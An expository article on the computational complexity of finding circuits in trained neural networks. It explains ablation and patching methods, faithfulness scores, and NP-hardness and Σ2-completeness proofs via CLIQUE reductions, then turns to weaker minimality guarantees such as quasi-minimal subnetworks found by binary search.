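# The computational cost of finding subnetworks inside trained neural networks

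## What a subnetwork is and how many there are

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program does its job well. Nobody writes down the rules that a trained network follows, and they are hard to work out from the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to recover those rules, and much of its work is searching for subnetworks. A subnetwork, which papers often call a circuit, is a subset of a trained network's parts and of the connections between them, usually spread over several layers. Researchers hope that a small subnetwork will account for something the whole network does, such as recognising a dog in a photograph or naming the right person at the end of a sentence. The cost of the search depends on what counts as a part,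 what counts as success and how many candidate subnetworks there are.

### The network as a graph

The smallest part of a neural network is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Running the whole network once on one input is called a forward pass, which is the basic unit for measuring how much computation a search takes.

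Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer contains attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Both read the residual stream and add their output to it, so later layers can use the output of earlier ones. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the end of a sentence may copy in information about a name that came earlier. MLP blocks are banks of neurons that process each position separately. After the last layer, the network turns the list at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

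In the computation graph, each node is a part of the model, and an edge runs from one node to another wherever the output of the first forms part of the input of the second. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) explains that the output of any part can influence every later part because the residual stream is a running sum. Edges therefore join distant layers as well as neighbouring ones. An attention head reads the stream through three separate inputs. The query and key inputs together determine how strongly one position draws on another, and the value input supplies what the head copies. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) follows the common practice of giving each of the three its own incoming edges, since a head may depend on different earlier parts for its query and its value.

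Researchers can choose what to treat as a node. In an image classifier, a natural choice is the filter, a small pattern detector that the network slides across the picture. Nodes can also be as large as whole layers or as small as single neurons. This choice greatly affects the size of the problem. The five models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they are the neurons inside the blocks.

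### Making a concept or a behaviour testable

Researchers must specify what a subnetwork is supposed to do before they can search for it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Researchers pick a behaviour, collect inputs that elicit it and choose a metric for it. They also decide what the nodes are before they start removing parts of the network to see what changes.

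A behaviour here is a measurable output pattern on a set of inputs. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a language model should continue with "Mary". The rule is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The measurement is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, on 100,000 such sentences. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

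A concept is a property of inputs, such as "dog" or "plural subject". Researchers test for a concept by comparing inputs that have it with inputs that lack it, preferably alike in everything else. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) pairs "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet", which differ only in whether the subject is plural. Researchers can also use the same pair to test a behaviour, by measuring whether the model favours "are" over "is".

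Still, the two targets differ, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats them separately. The target for a behaviour is a subnetwork that runs all the way from input to output, while the target for a concept is the place inside the network that holds it, which researchers test by swapping the concept's value. In the paper's arithmetic example, adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 does not. To test whether certain numbers inside the model hold the carry, a researcher runs the model on 17 + 25, replaces those numbers with their values from a run on 30 + 47, and checks whether the answer changes from 42 to 32.

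Testing a subnetwork for a behaviour means switching off everything outside it, which is called ablation. Later parts of the network still need input from the ablated parts, so each ablated part's output is replaced with a stand-in value. The simplest is zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, because later parts may depend on the average output of an earlier part as a constant offset, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They instead used the mean output over a reference set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever stays constant. The choice of reference set matters because every IOI sentence repeats a name. A mean over IOI sentences would still carry the fact of the repetition, which is part of the information needed for the answer, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences of the same form with three different names.

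The method is called activation patching when the stand-in comes from a run on a contrasting input. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which makes "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. Each edge in the graph has a number i, which is 1 if the edge belongs to the subnetwork and 0 if not. If z is the value that arrives along the edge in the current run, and z′ is the value from the run on the contrasting input, each node receives the sum of i·z + (1 − i)·z′ over its incoming edges. Setting every i to 1 gives the ordinary network, and setting every i to 0 gives the network running on the contrasting input. The main argument for activation patching is that every stand-in is a value the network really produces. The drawback is that it hides the effect of anything the two inputs share. For example, a head that makes the model produce a name,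 but doesn't affect which name, will appear to do nothing.

The choice of stand-in can decide the result, so a score is very hard to interpret unless the ablation method is stated. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), subnetworks kept an accuracy of 0.14 to 0.68 under mean ablation, while zero ablation made the larger models fail almost completely. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but that the resulting subnetworks were less satisfying on inspection. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) retested the IOI subnetwork that Wang and colleagues had published and found its score highly sensitive to such details of the test.

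The score in question is usually faithfulness, which is how closely the subnetwork, with everything else ablated, reproduces the behaviour of the full network. Write m for the chosen measurement, N for the full network, C for the subnetwork and "empty" for the network with every part ablated. Mueller and colleagues, in the benchmark, define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(N) − m(empty))

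Suppose the full network has an average logit difference of 3.5 on IOI sentences, and 0.5 remains when everything is ablated. A subnetwork that reaches 2.9 then has a faithfulness of (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8. A value of 0 means the subnetwork recovers nothing, and a value of 1 means it matches the full network on this measurement. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the logit of the correct name relative to the wrong one, and a subnetwork that leaves out such heads might reach 4.1 in this example, for a faithfulness of 1.2. A score above 1 may be welcome when the goal is to find the parts that help with the task, but a subnetwork meant to explain what the model actually does should score 1. The whole network always scores exactly 1, so faithfulness is of little use without considering size. Researchers therefore also ask for minimality, the absence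 of needless parts, which can be defined more or less strictly.

### Neurons, directions and subnetworks

Some targets take less computation to find than a subnetwork, and a single neuron takes the least. Neurons form a finite list, and a researcher can ablate them one at a time, with one forward pass for each. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such targets, describes a case where this worked well. Researchers found neurons in an image-generating network that control whether trees or windows appear, and confirmed their role by forcing them on and off.

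A direction, the next step up from a single neuron, is a weighted combination of the activations in one layer. A direction that represents one property is called a feature. Directions are more flexible than neurons, but there are infinitely many, so researchers can't test them one by one. They have to fit the weights instead, for example by training a small classifier to tell plural subjects from singular ones.

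One reason to prefer directions to neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks, including one that was given five features to store in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because the features overlap, a reading of one picks up a little of the others. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active together.

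Under superposition, a single neuron responds to several unrelated properties. Such neurons, called polysemantic, are common in language models, but they do not prove the superposition hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that perfectly perpendicular features also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. They define superposition more strictly, requiring that feature directions overlap and that a single decoding procedure recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Researchers disagree about how much this hampers work with plain neurons, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, think the problem has been overstated.

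A direction can handle overlap within its own layer, but it cannot show a computation spread across several layers. In IOI, some heads detect the repeated name, and later heads use that result to copy the other name instead. Finding a direction for "John occurs twice" halfway up the network shows that the information is present there, but not which parts computed it or whether anything later uses it. Mueller and colleagues warn in their survey that a classifier can find a property in a layer's activity that plays no causal role in the output.

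Testing parts one at a time can miss redundant ones. Suppose a network has two separate routes to the right answer, either of which is enough. Ablating either route alone changes nothing, so both seem useless, and their role shows only when they are ablated together. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect. When they ablated at once all the heads they had identified as copying the name into the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Parts therefore have to be judged in combination, and the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable.

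### Counting the subsets

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 parts. If the layers are numbered l = 0 to 11, the sources before layer l are the token embedding (the list of numbers that represents the text as it enters the network) and the 13 parts in each earlier layer, for a total of 1 + 13l.

- The 12 heads of the layer have three inputs each, 36 together, and every source has an edge to every one of them. That gives 36(1 + 13l) edges, and over all layers 36 × 870 = 31,320.
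- The MLP block comes after the heads of its own layer, so it has 12 more sources, 13(l + 1) in total. Over all layers this gives 13 × 78 = 1,014.
- The final output reads from the embedding and all 156 parts, which adds 157.

The total is 32,491 edges. Hanna and colleagues give exactly this figure, and Conmy and colleagues round it to 32,000.

A subnetwork is defined by choosing whether to keep each of the 32,491 edges, so there are 2^32,491 possible subnetworks, or about 10^9,781. Some behave identically, because keeping or removing an edge makes no difference if it leads out of a node that receives only stand-in values. Excluding these duplicates barely makes the search easier. Keeping all the edges from the embedding and all the edges into the output would ensure that every part stays connected at both ends, and the other 31,890 edges would still allow about 10^9,600 choices. Searching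 only for small subnetworks also leaves too many to test. Hanna and colleagues aim for 1 to 2% of the edges, and there are about 10^789 ways to choose just 1%. Ablating every edge individually takes 32,491 forward passes per input, while every pair takes about 528 million and every triple about 5.7 trillion.

The count rises quickly with larger models and finer graphs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, uses a graph of Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, and Bhaskar and colleagues use one of CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every part a separate node at each token position, because a head may matter at one word and not at the next. The graph therefore also grows with the length of the sentence.

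| Model | Separate nodes for token positions | Edges | Possible subsets | Source of edge count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | no | 32,491 | 10^9,781 | Hanna and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-2B | no | over 79,000 | over 10^23,700 | Sun |
| GPT-2 Small, on IOI | yes | about 593,000 | about 10^179,000 | *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* |
| CodeLlama-13B | no | 3.88 million | about 10^1,170,000 | Bhaskar and colleagues |
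| Llama-3-8B, on IOI | yes | about 25.7 million | about 10^7,750,000 | *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* |

Trying every subset is infeasible for any of these, but that alone does not make the problem hard. A road map also contains exponentially many routes between two cities, yet a navigation program finds the shortest in a fraction of a second, because road lengths add up and the program can rule out most routes without checking them. Whether subnetworks allow a similar shortcut depends on the structure of the problem, not on how many subnetworks there are.

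## Why finding the smallest subnetwork is intractable

The kind of shortcut that makes route-finding fast probably doesn't exist for subnetworks in general. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that no fast algorithm finds the smallest faithful subnetwork in every network, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Their proofs concern multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer of neurons feeds only the next one. They define a subnetwork as a set of neurons with all the connections among them. Leaving a neuron out is equivalent to ablating it with zeros, so it contributes nothing to later layers.

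### What makes a problem hard

Complexity theory is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most about n^c steps on an input of size n, for some fixed number c. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if it has a polynomial-time algorithm, because exponential growth quickly makes computation impractical. For n = 100, n^3 is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30. The class of problems with a polynomial-time algorithm is called P.

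NP is a wider class of yes-or-no problems, containing every problem in which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A graph is a set of points called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them, and a clique is a group of vertices in which an edge joins every pair. The problem CLIQUE, which is in NP, asks whether a given graph contains a clique of k vertices. Checking a proposed group of 20 means looking up 190 pairs, but a graph of 1,000 vertices has about 3 × 10^41 groups of 20 to choose from.

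A reduction is a fast procedure that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If CLIQUE reduces to a second problem, a fast algorithm for the second problem would also give a fast algorithm for CLIQUE. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. CLIQUE is NP-complete, so reducing it to a new problem proves that the new problem is NP-hard. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm. If it is true, no NP-hard problem has one.

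### Turning a graph into a network

The yes-or-no version of the subnetwork problem starts from a multilayer perceptron, one input and a budget of neurons. Does some subnetwork within the budget give the same output on that input as the full network? An algorithm that found the smallest subnetwork would settle this at once, so the search is at least as hard as the question. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, had already outlined how CLIQUE reduces to it. Given a graph and a number k, they build a network with four layers:

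- One input neuron receives the value 1 and passes it on.
- One neuron per vertex receives that 1 and outputs 1.
- One neuron per edge adds up the outputs of the vertex neurons at its two ends and subtracts 1. (In the usual terms, it has a bias of −1.) Negative sums become zero, so it outputs 1 if both vertex neurons are present and 0 if either is missing.
- One output neuron adds up the edge neurons and subtracts k(k − 1)/2 − 1. The network's output is 1 if the result is above 0, and 0 otherwise.

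A clique of k vertices contains k(k − 1)/2 edges, and the network outputs 1 exactly when at least that many edge neurons are active. The budget is just enough for a clique's k vertex neurons and k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons, plus the input and output neurons.

When k = 3, the clique is a triangle, the output neuron subtracts 2, and the budget is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons. Two example graphs each have the vertices A, B, C and D and four edges, so each gives a network of 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10 neurons. In the full network, all four edge neurons are active, the output neuron computes 4 − 2 = 2, and the network outputs 1.

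In one graph, the edges AB, BC and AC form a triangle, and the edge CD connects C to a fourth vertex, D. A subnetwork can keep the input and output neurons, the vertex neurons A, B and C, and the edge neurons AB, BC and AC. This subnetwork has exactly 8 neurons and also outputs 3 − 2 = 1.

In the other graph, the edges AB, BC, CD and DA form a square. A faithful subnetwork still needs three active edge neurons, but any three sides of a square touch all four corners, so it also needs four vertex neurons. That makes 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 neurons. Dropping a corner leaves only two active edge neurons, and 2 − 2 = 0 is not above 0. No faithful subnetwork fits the budget of 8 because the square contains no triangle.

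The same reasoning works for any k. A faithful subnetwork needs at least k(k − 1)/2 active edge neurons, which leaves room in the budget for only k vertex neurons. Since k vertices form only k(k − 1)/2 pairs, an edge must join every pair. Building the network from the graph takes little time, so a fast method for finding smallest subnetworks would also solve CLIQUE quickly. The problem is therefore NP-hard. It is also in NP, because a single run is enough to check a proposed subnetwork, so it is NP-complete.

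### One input or every input

Researchers normally test a subnetwork on a finite set of inputs, such as IOI sentences. Adolfi and colleagues call this a local question. Checking a candidate on a thousand inputs takes a thousand runs, so the local problem is in NP. In a global question, the subnetwork must match the full network on every possible input. A network with 100 on-off input units has about 10^30 possible inputs, which is too many to run.

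The CLIQUE construction already shows that the global question is NP-hard. Its network has a single input neuron, and when that neuron receives 0, nothing fires in the full network or in any subnetwork, so their outputs agree. The global question is even harder than this shows, because it is complete for Σ2 (Sigma-2), the class one level above NP. Solving a problem in NP means finding an object that passes one quick check. For a problem in Σ2, the object must pass a quick check against every possible challenge. Here the object is a subnetwork and the challenges are the inputs. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) equivalently define Σ2 as the class of problems that would be in NP if any question in NP could be answered instantly.

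The proof of Σ2-completeness starts from a logical formula that is true for all values of its variables. The formula is a list of alternatives, each made of three conditions, and it is true whenever at least one alternative holds. The problem is to decide whether some k of the alternatives are enough to keep the formula always true. Adolfi and colleagues build a network that computes the formula, in which each alternative kept adds two neurons to the subnetwork. Finding a small subnetwork that is faithful on all inputs then means finding a short list of alternatives of which at least one always holds.

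A related problem, deciding which inputs a fixed system can do without, shows how much the two standards can differ. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studied a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible levels. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction on the 510 distinct test inputs, but 15 were necessary to do so on all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible combinations. For each of the four added blocks, Simas found two inputs that differ only in that block and receive different predictions. Some of the 4.3 billion combinations look nothing like handwriting, which is one reason a researcher may not want to insist on every possible input.

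Simas also showed that the extra level of difficulty comes from having to choose which inputs to keep. Suppose a controller brakes when two hazard sensors read 00, steers at 01 and continues at 10 or 11. If all four readings can occur, both sensors are needed. If only 00 and 11 can occur, either sensor is enough by itself. When every combination of inputs is possible, there is always exactly one smallest set of inputs that preserves the decisions, so the only work is to prove that each of the other inputs is irrelevant. For systems described by a compact program, deciding whether a set within a given size limit preserves the decisions is then complete for coNP, the class of problems in which a "no" has a short proof, such as a counterexample. When combinations are missing, there may be several sets to choose from, and the problem becomes Σ2-complete. Searching for an internal subnetwork involves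 both choosing a candidate and checking it, even when every input is allowed.

Adolfi and colleagues think the gap between local and global questions partly explains why subnetworks that look faithful on a test set can fail on other inputs. The theorem implies only that no fast method can rule out such failures for every network, not that a locally faithful subnetwork will fail on other inputs.

### Other questions about subnetworks

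A faithful subnetwork is sufficient, meaning it produces the output without the rest of the network. Researchers also ask which neurons a network needs, or which ones control its output. Most of these questions are computationally hard too.

The ablation problem is to change the output by removing as few neurons as possible. The patching problem is to produce a second input's output by patching in as few of that input's activations as possible. A necessary set shares at least one neuron with every sufficient subnetwork, so removing the set breaks them all. Input and output neurons belong to every sufficient subnetwork, so the question is only interesting for the neurons in between. The robustness problem is the opposite of ablation. It is to decide whether the output stays the same under every possible removal of up to k neurons from a chosen region. The counting problem is to find how many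 faithful subnetworks of a given size there are. #P is the class of such counting problems, and every problem in NP or Σ2 would become easy if these could be solved quickly.

| Question | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a small sufficient subnetwork? | NP-complete | Σ2-complete |
| Does ablating a few neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does patching a few neurons produce the other input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
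| Is there a small necessary set? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive every small ablation? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| How many small sufficient subnetworks are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which neurons respond to a concept? | polynomial time | open |

The patching result matters because many researchers reject zero ablation as arbitrary. Using a better replacement value than zero may make the resulting subnetwork more meaningful, but it does not make the search easier in the worst case.

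It would help to know how many small faithful subnetworks there are, because if there were many, even a crude search would probably find one. In the CLIQUE network with k = 3, the number of faithful subnetworks with 8 neurons equals the number of triangles in the graph. Counting subnetworks is therefore at least as hard as counting cliques, which is #P-hard when k can be any number.

### Judging neurons separately and together

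The last row of the table is the exception. The researcher supplies a threshold, inputs that show a concept and inputs that lack it. The task is to find at least k neurons whose activation reaches the threshold on every input with the concept and stays below it on every input without it. A program runs the network once on each input, records all the activations and checks each neuron separately. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, this takes 2,000 forward passes, however many neurons the network has.

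Finding k neurons is not much harder than finding one, because each neuron passes or fails independently of the others and the answer is the list of those that pass. The researcher can also require that silencing each neuron changes some behaviour. This adds a round of tests for each neuron, but the total work remains polynomial.

Ablation is hard because neurons can matter only in combination. Adolfi and colleagues prove this with another network built from a graph. Each vertex neuron receives +1 from one neuron and −2 from another, called its suppressor. The sum is negative, so the vertex neuron stays at 0 until someone ablates the suppressor. The edge neurons and the output neuron work as before.

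For the triangle with the extra edge, again with k = 3, this network has 16 neurons between input and output, and its output is 0. Ablating any single neuron or any of the 120 pairs leaves the output unchanged. Of the 560 possible sets of three, only the suppressors of A, B and C change the output when ablated. Single ablations give the same result for all 16 neurons, so they don't narrow the search. In a larger graph the right set might have 20 members, and ablating any smaller set would leave the output unchanged.

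Barceló and colleagues found the same contrast in earlier work on explaining decisions by their inputs. They studied sufficient reasons, which are sets of input features whose values settle the decision whatever the other features are. In their example, an automatic journal editor rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. These two features are a sufficient reason because the paper would be rejected whatever its other properties were. For a perceptron without hidden layers, finding the smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time. Such a network adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, so each feature contributes its own amount, and a program can rank the features and fix the most important ones first. In a network with hidden layers, the effect of one feature depends on the others, and the same problem is Σ2-complete.

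### Small subnetworks, shallow networks and approximate answers

An NP-hard problem can still be manageable when some quantity k is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for k if an algorithm solves it in f(k) · n^c steps, where n is the input size, c is a constant, and f depends only on k but can grow arbitrarily fast. For a fixed k, the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the network, so large networks can remain manageable when k is small.

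Suppose a researcher looks for 10 neurons in a model with 229,376, the smallest neuron count among the five models that Li and Subramani studied. An algorithm that took 2^10 · n steps would need about 235 million, which a modern computer can do quickly. Trying every set of 10 neurons would mean checking about 10^47 sets. If a second conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], is true, W[1]-hard problems have no fast algorithm of the kind in the first case. FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems, and W[1] is analogous to NP in ordinary complexity theory.

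CLIQUE is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the clique size k, and the reduction shows that finding a smallest subnetwork is W[1]-hard too. The network it builds always has four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and no connection weight above 1. The largest bias and the size of the subnetwork depend only on k. The search therefore remains intractable even when all of these quantities are small at once, so restricting it to shallow networks or small subnetworks does not help. Limiting the total number of neurons does help, but only because it becomes feasible to try every subset.

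Barceló and colleagues used the same finer scale to prove that some questions about a network's inputs are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones, and took this as support for the common belief that shallow networks are easier to interpret. Adolfi and colleagues found no comparable advantage for shallow networks when the questions are about subnetworks. They also showed that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer.

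Robustness on a given input is easier to check. If the region under test has 20 neurons, there are 2^20 (about a million) sets to ablate, whatever the size of the rest of the network. A researcher who already suspects a small group of neurons can therefore test every combination within it. This method can guarantee robustness on all inputs only if the number of input neurons is also small.

Approximate answers would also be useful, since a subnetwork of 110 neurons may work almost as well as one of 100. Inapproximability results limit how close an answer a fast algorithm can guarantee. For sufficient subnetworks, Adolfi and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a size arbitrarily close to the smallest, even if its running time may grow as the required accuracy increases. This also rules out a polynomial-time method that guarantees at most some fixed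 number of extra neurons.

Their proof uses another graph problem, vertex cover, which asks for the fewest vertices that touch every edge. It requires every hidden neuron in the subnetwork to keep at least one of the neurons that feed it, a condition the definitions leave implicit. Without that condition, a much smaller subnetwork would be faithful, because some neurons in the construction output 1 when they receive no input.

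The results for ablation and patching do not have this weakness and are stronger. Unless FPT = W[1], no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set at most c times the size of the smallest, for any constant c. Adolfi and colleagues also argue that the problem stays intractable even if the algorithm may fail on a few inputs or with a small probability, but they only sketch this argument, and it relies on further conjectures.

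### How far the results reach

These are all worst-case results, which mean that any fast algorithm must fail on some networks. The networks in the proofs have weights that Adolfi and colleagues chose by hand to encode graphs, and training may never produce anything like them. Many NP-hard problems are easy on the instances that arise in practice, and finding subnetworks could be one of them.

Adolfi and colleagues reply that too little is known about trained networks to assume they have structure that makes the search easier, so the worst case is the right place to start. They add that experiments so far also suggest the problem is hard, since existing search methods often return subnetworks that are unfaithful or needlessly large, and different methods disagree. These results are weak evidence on their own, because a poor method can fail on an easy problem and faithfulness scores depend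 heavily on how the test ablates the rest of the network.

Adolfi and colleagues consider whether redundancy in a network might make the search easier. If many subnetworks can do the same job, a search should find one of them sooner, but the researcher is then left with several competing explanations. No one has yet explored whether learned weights make the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues suggest measuring these weights for structure that separates easy cases from hard ones, and then proving results about average cases.

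Knowing the digit classifier's structure let Simas settle the question for all 4.3 billion inputs without having to run them all. The decision tree has 121 endpoints, each covering a block of inputs that receive the same prediction, so it was enough to compare these blocks with one another. Nobody has a comparable description of what a large language model does on all its inputs.

The proofs also cover only exact agreement on an output that is either 0 or 1, while a researcher may be happy with a subnetwork that recovers 90% of a logit difference. It is unclear whether accepting an approximate match makes the problem easier. Adolfi and colleagues point out that relaxing whole numbers to continuous ones can make a hard problem easy but does not always do so, and they leave approximate outputs to later work.

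Although the proofs are about perceptrons, they also matter for searches among single neurons in transformers. Transformers contain MLP blocks, so any method for finding the smallest set of neurons in an arbitrary transformer would face the same difficulties. The proofs do not cover coarser graphs in which whole attention heads are the nodes. These graphs are smaller, but GPT-2 Small's 156 heads and MLP blocks still have about 10^47 subsets.

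Adolfi and colleagues described their 2024 results as lower bounds on the difficulty of real interpretability questions. The results do set such bounds for methods meant to work on every network. For example, the search that Conmy and colleagues proposed removes one part at a time and runs in polynomial time, so if P ≠ NP, it must miss the smallest subnetwork on some networks. The theorems don't give a lower bound for any particular trained model.

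These intractability results also depend on two conjectures, P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1]. Adolfi and colleagues described both as unproved in April 2025, and Simas still made a result conditional on P ≠ NP in 2026. FPT ≠ W[1] is the stronger assumption, because P = NP would make it false. If FPT ≠ W[1] were false but P ≠ NP were true, the search would still be NP-hard, even in networks with four layers, but there might be a fast method for finding small subnetworks. If P = NP, even the Σ2-complete problems would have polynomial-time algorithms, though these might not be practical.

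A practical approach to the NP-complete problems, which does not depend on either conjecture, is to translate them into satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Any problem in NP can be translated this way efficiently. SAT is also NP-complete, but after decades of improvement, SAT solvers often handle large formulas well. In a translation of the subnetwork problem, one variable per neuron would record whether to keep it, and the rest of the formula would express the network's arithmetic and the budget.

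Adolfi and colleagues propose translating the local versions of sufficiency, ablation and patching into a formula, but they do not test this. The formula would have to describe every neuron's calculation, so it would be enormous for a language model. The global version of sufficiency has no efficient translation of this kind unless NP and Σ2 are the same class. The remaining option is to look for a weaker target than the smallest subnetwork. Adolfi and colleagues identified one, the quasi-minimal subnetwork, that a polynomial-time algorithm can always find.

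## Weaker guarantees that can be computed

A quasi-minimal subnetwork is faithful and contains at least one breaking point, a part whose removal makes the subnetwork unfaithful. Its other parts may all be useless. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) ranks quasi-minimality as the weakest of four kinds of minimality and shows how a search can reach each one. It also replaces the usual test on sample inputs with a proof that covers every input in a small region.

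### Four strengths of minimality

All four kinds require the subnetwork to be faithful. They differ in what else must be true:

- In a quasi-minimal subnetwork, at least one part is a breaking point.
- In a locally minimal subnetwork, removing any single part breaks it.
- In a subset-minimal subnetwork, removing any group of parts breaks it, however large the group.
- A cardinally minimal subnetwork has the fewest parts of all the faithful subnetworks in the network. This is the target that is NP-hard to find.

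Hadad and colleagues illustrate the differences with a toy network that uses XOR, an operation that outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Two equal values therefore cancel out. The network receives two bits, x1 and x2, and its output is the XOR of six nodes:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

Since v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5, the output is always x2. A subnetwork counts as faithful if it also outputs x2 for all four possible inputs, with removed nodes contributing 0.

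The subnetwork {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} is quasi-minimal, because removing v1 leaves two cancelling pairs and an output of 0. Hadad and colleagues present it as only quasi-minimal, but it is also locally minimal. Removing v2, for example, leaves v3 with nothing to cancel it. The full network is a better example of one that is only quasi-minimal, since removing v6 changes nothing.

The subnetwork {v1, v2, v3} is locally minimal, because it outputs 0 without v1 and x1 XOR x2 without v2 or v3. It is not subset-minimal, because removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is faithful by itself. The subnetwork {v2, v4} is subset-minimal, because it computes x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) = x2 and neither node can do this alone. It is not cardinally minimal, because {v1}, which is cardinally minimal, computes x2 with one node.

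### How many checks each search needs

Hadad and colleagues measure the computation a search needs by the number of times it checks whether a candidate is faithful. The simplest search is a greedy pass, which starts with the full network and tests each part once in a fixed order, usually from the output back towards the input. It removes a part if what remains is still faithful. This takes n checks for n parts. A single pass does not guarantee local minimality, because a part that was necessary when the search tested it may become removable after later removals.

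An exhaustive search repeats the pass until a pass removes nothing, and the result is then locally minimal. In the worst case, each pass removes only one part, so the search takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 checks.

Binary search needs far fewer checks. The program lines up the parts and considers removing more and more of them from the front. The full network is faithful and an empty one is not, so the line must contain a breaking point, a part whose removal turns a faithful subnetwork into an unfaithful one. The program first checks whether the network is still faithful without the front half of the line. If it is, there is a breaking point in the back half, and if not, there is one in the front half. Each further check halves the stretch left to search, until only one part remains. The subnetwork consists of that part and everything behind it in the line.

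| Search | Guarantee | Checks for n parts | Checks for GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | quasi-minimal result | about log2 n | 15 |
| Greedy pass | meets a quasi-minimal subnetwork on the way | n | 32,491 |
| Exhaustive search | locally minimal result | order n², at most n(n + 1)/2 | up to about 528 million |

At 100 checks per second, binary search would take a fraction of a second, a greedy pass five and a half minutes, and an exhaustive search up to 61 days.

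Binary search is fast because it never tests most of the parts. If the order in the XOR network is v6, v5, v4, v3, v2, v1, the first check removes v6, v5 and v4, and the rest is faithful. The second also removes v3, which breaks it. The result is {v1, v2, v3}, with v3 as the breaking point. If the order is v1 to v6, the first check removes v1, v2 and v3, the second removes only v1, and neither leaves a faithful subnetwork. The search then returns all six nodes, with v1 as the breaking point. This result is also quasi-minimal, even though nothing has been removed. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using weights and gradients to steer the search towards smaller subnetworks, for example by placing seemingly unimportant parts first in the order. This may help in practice, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

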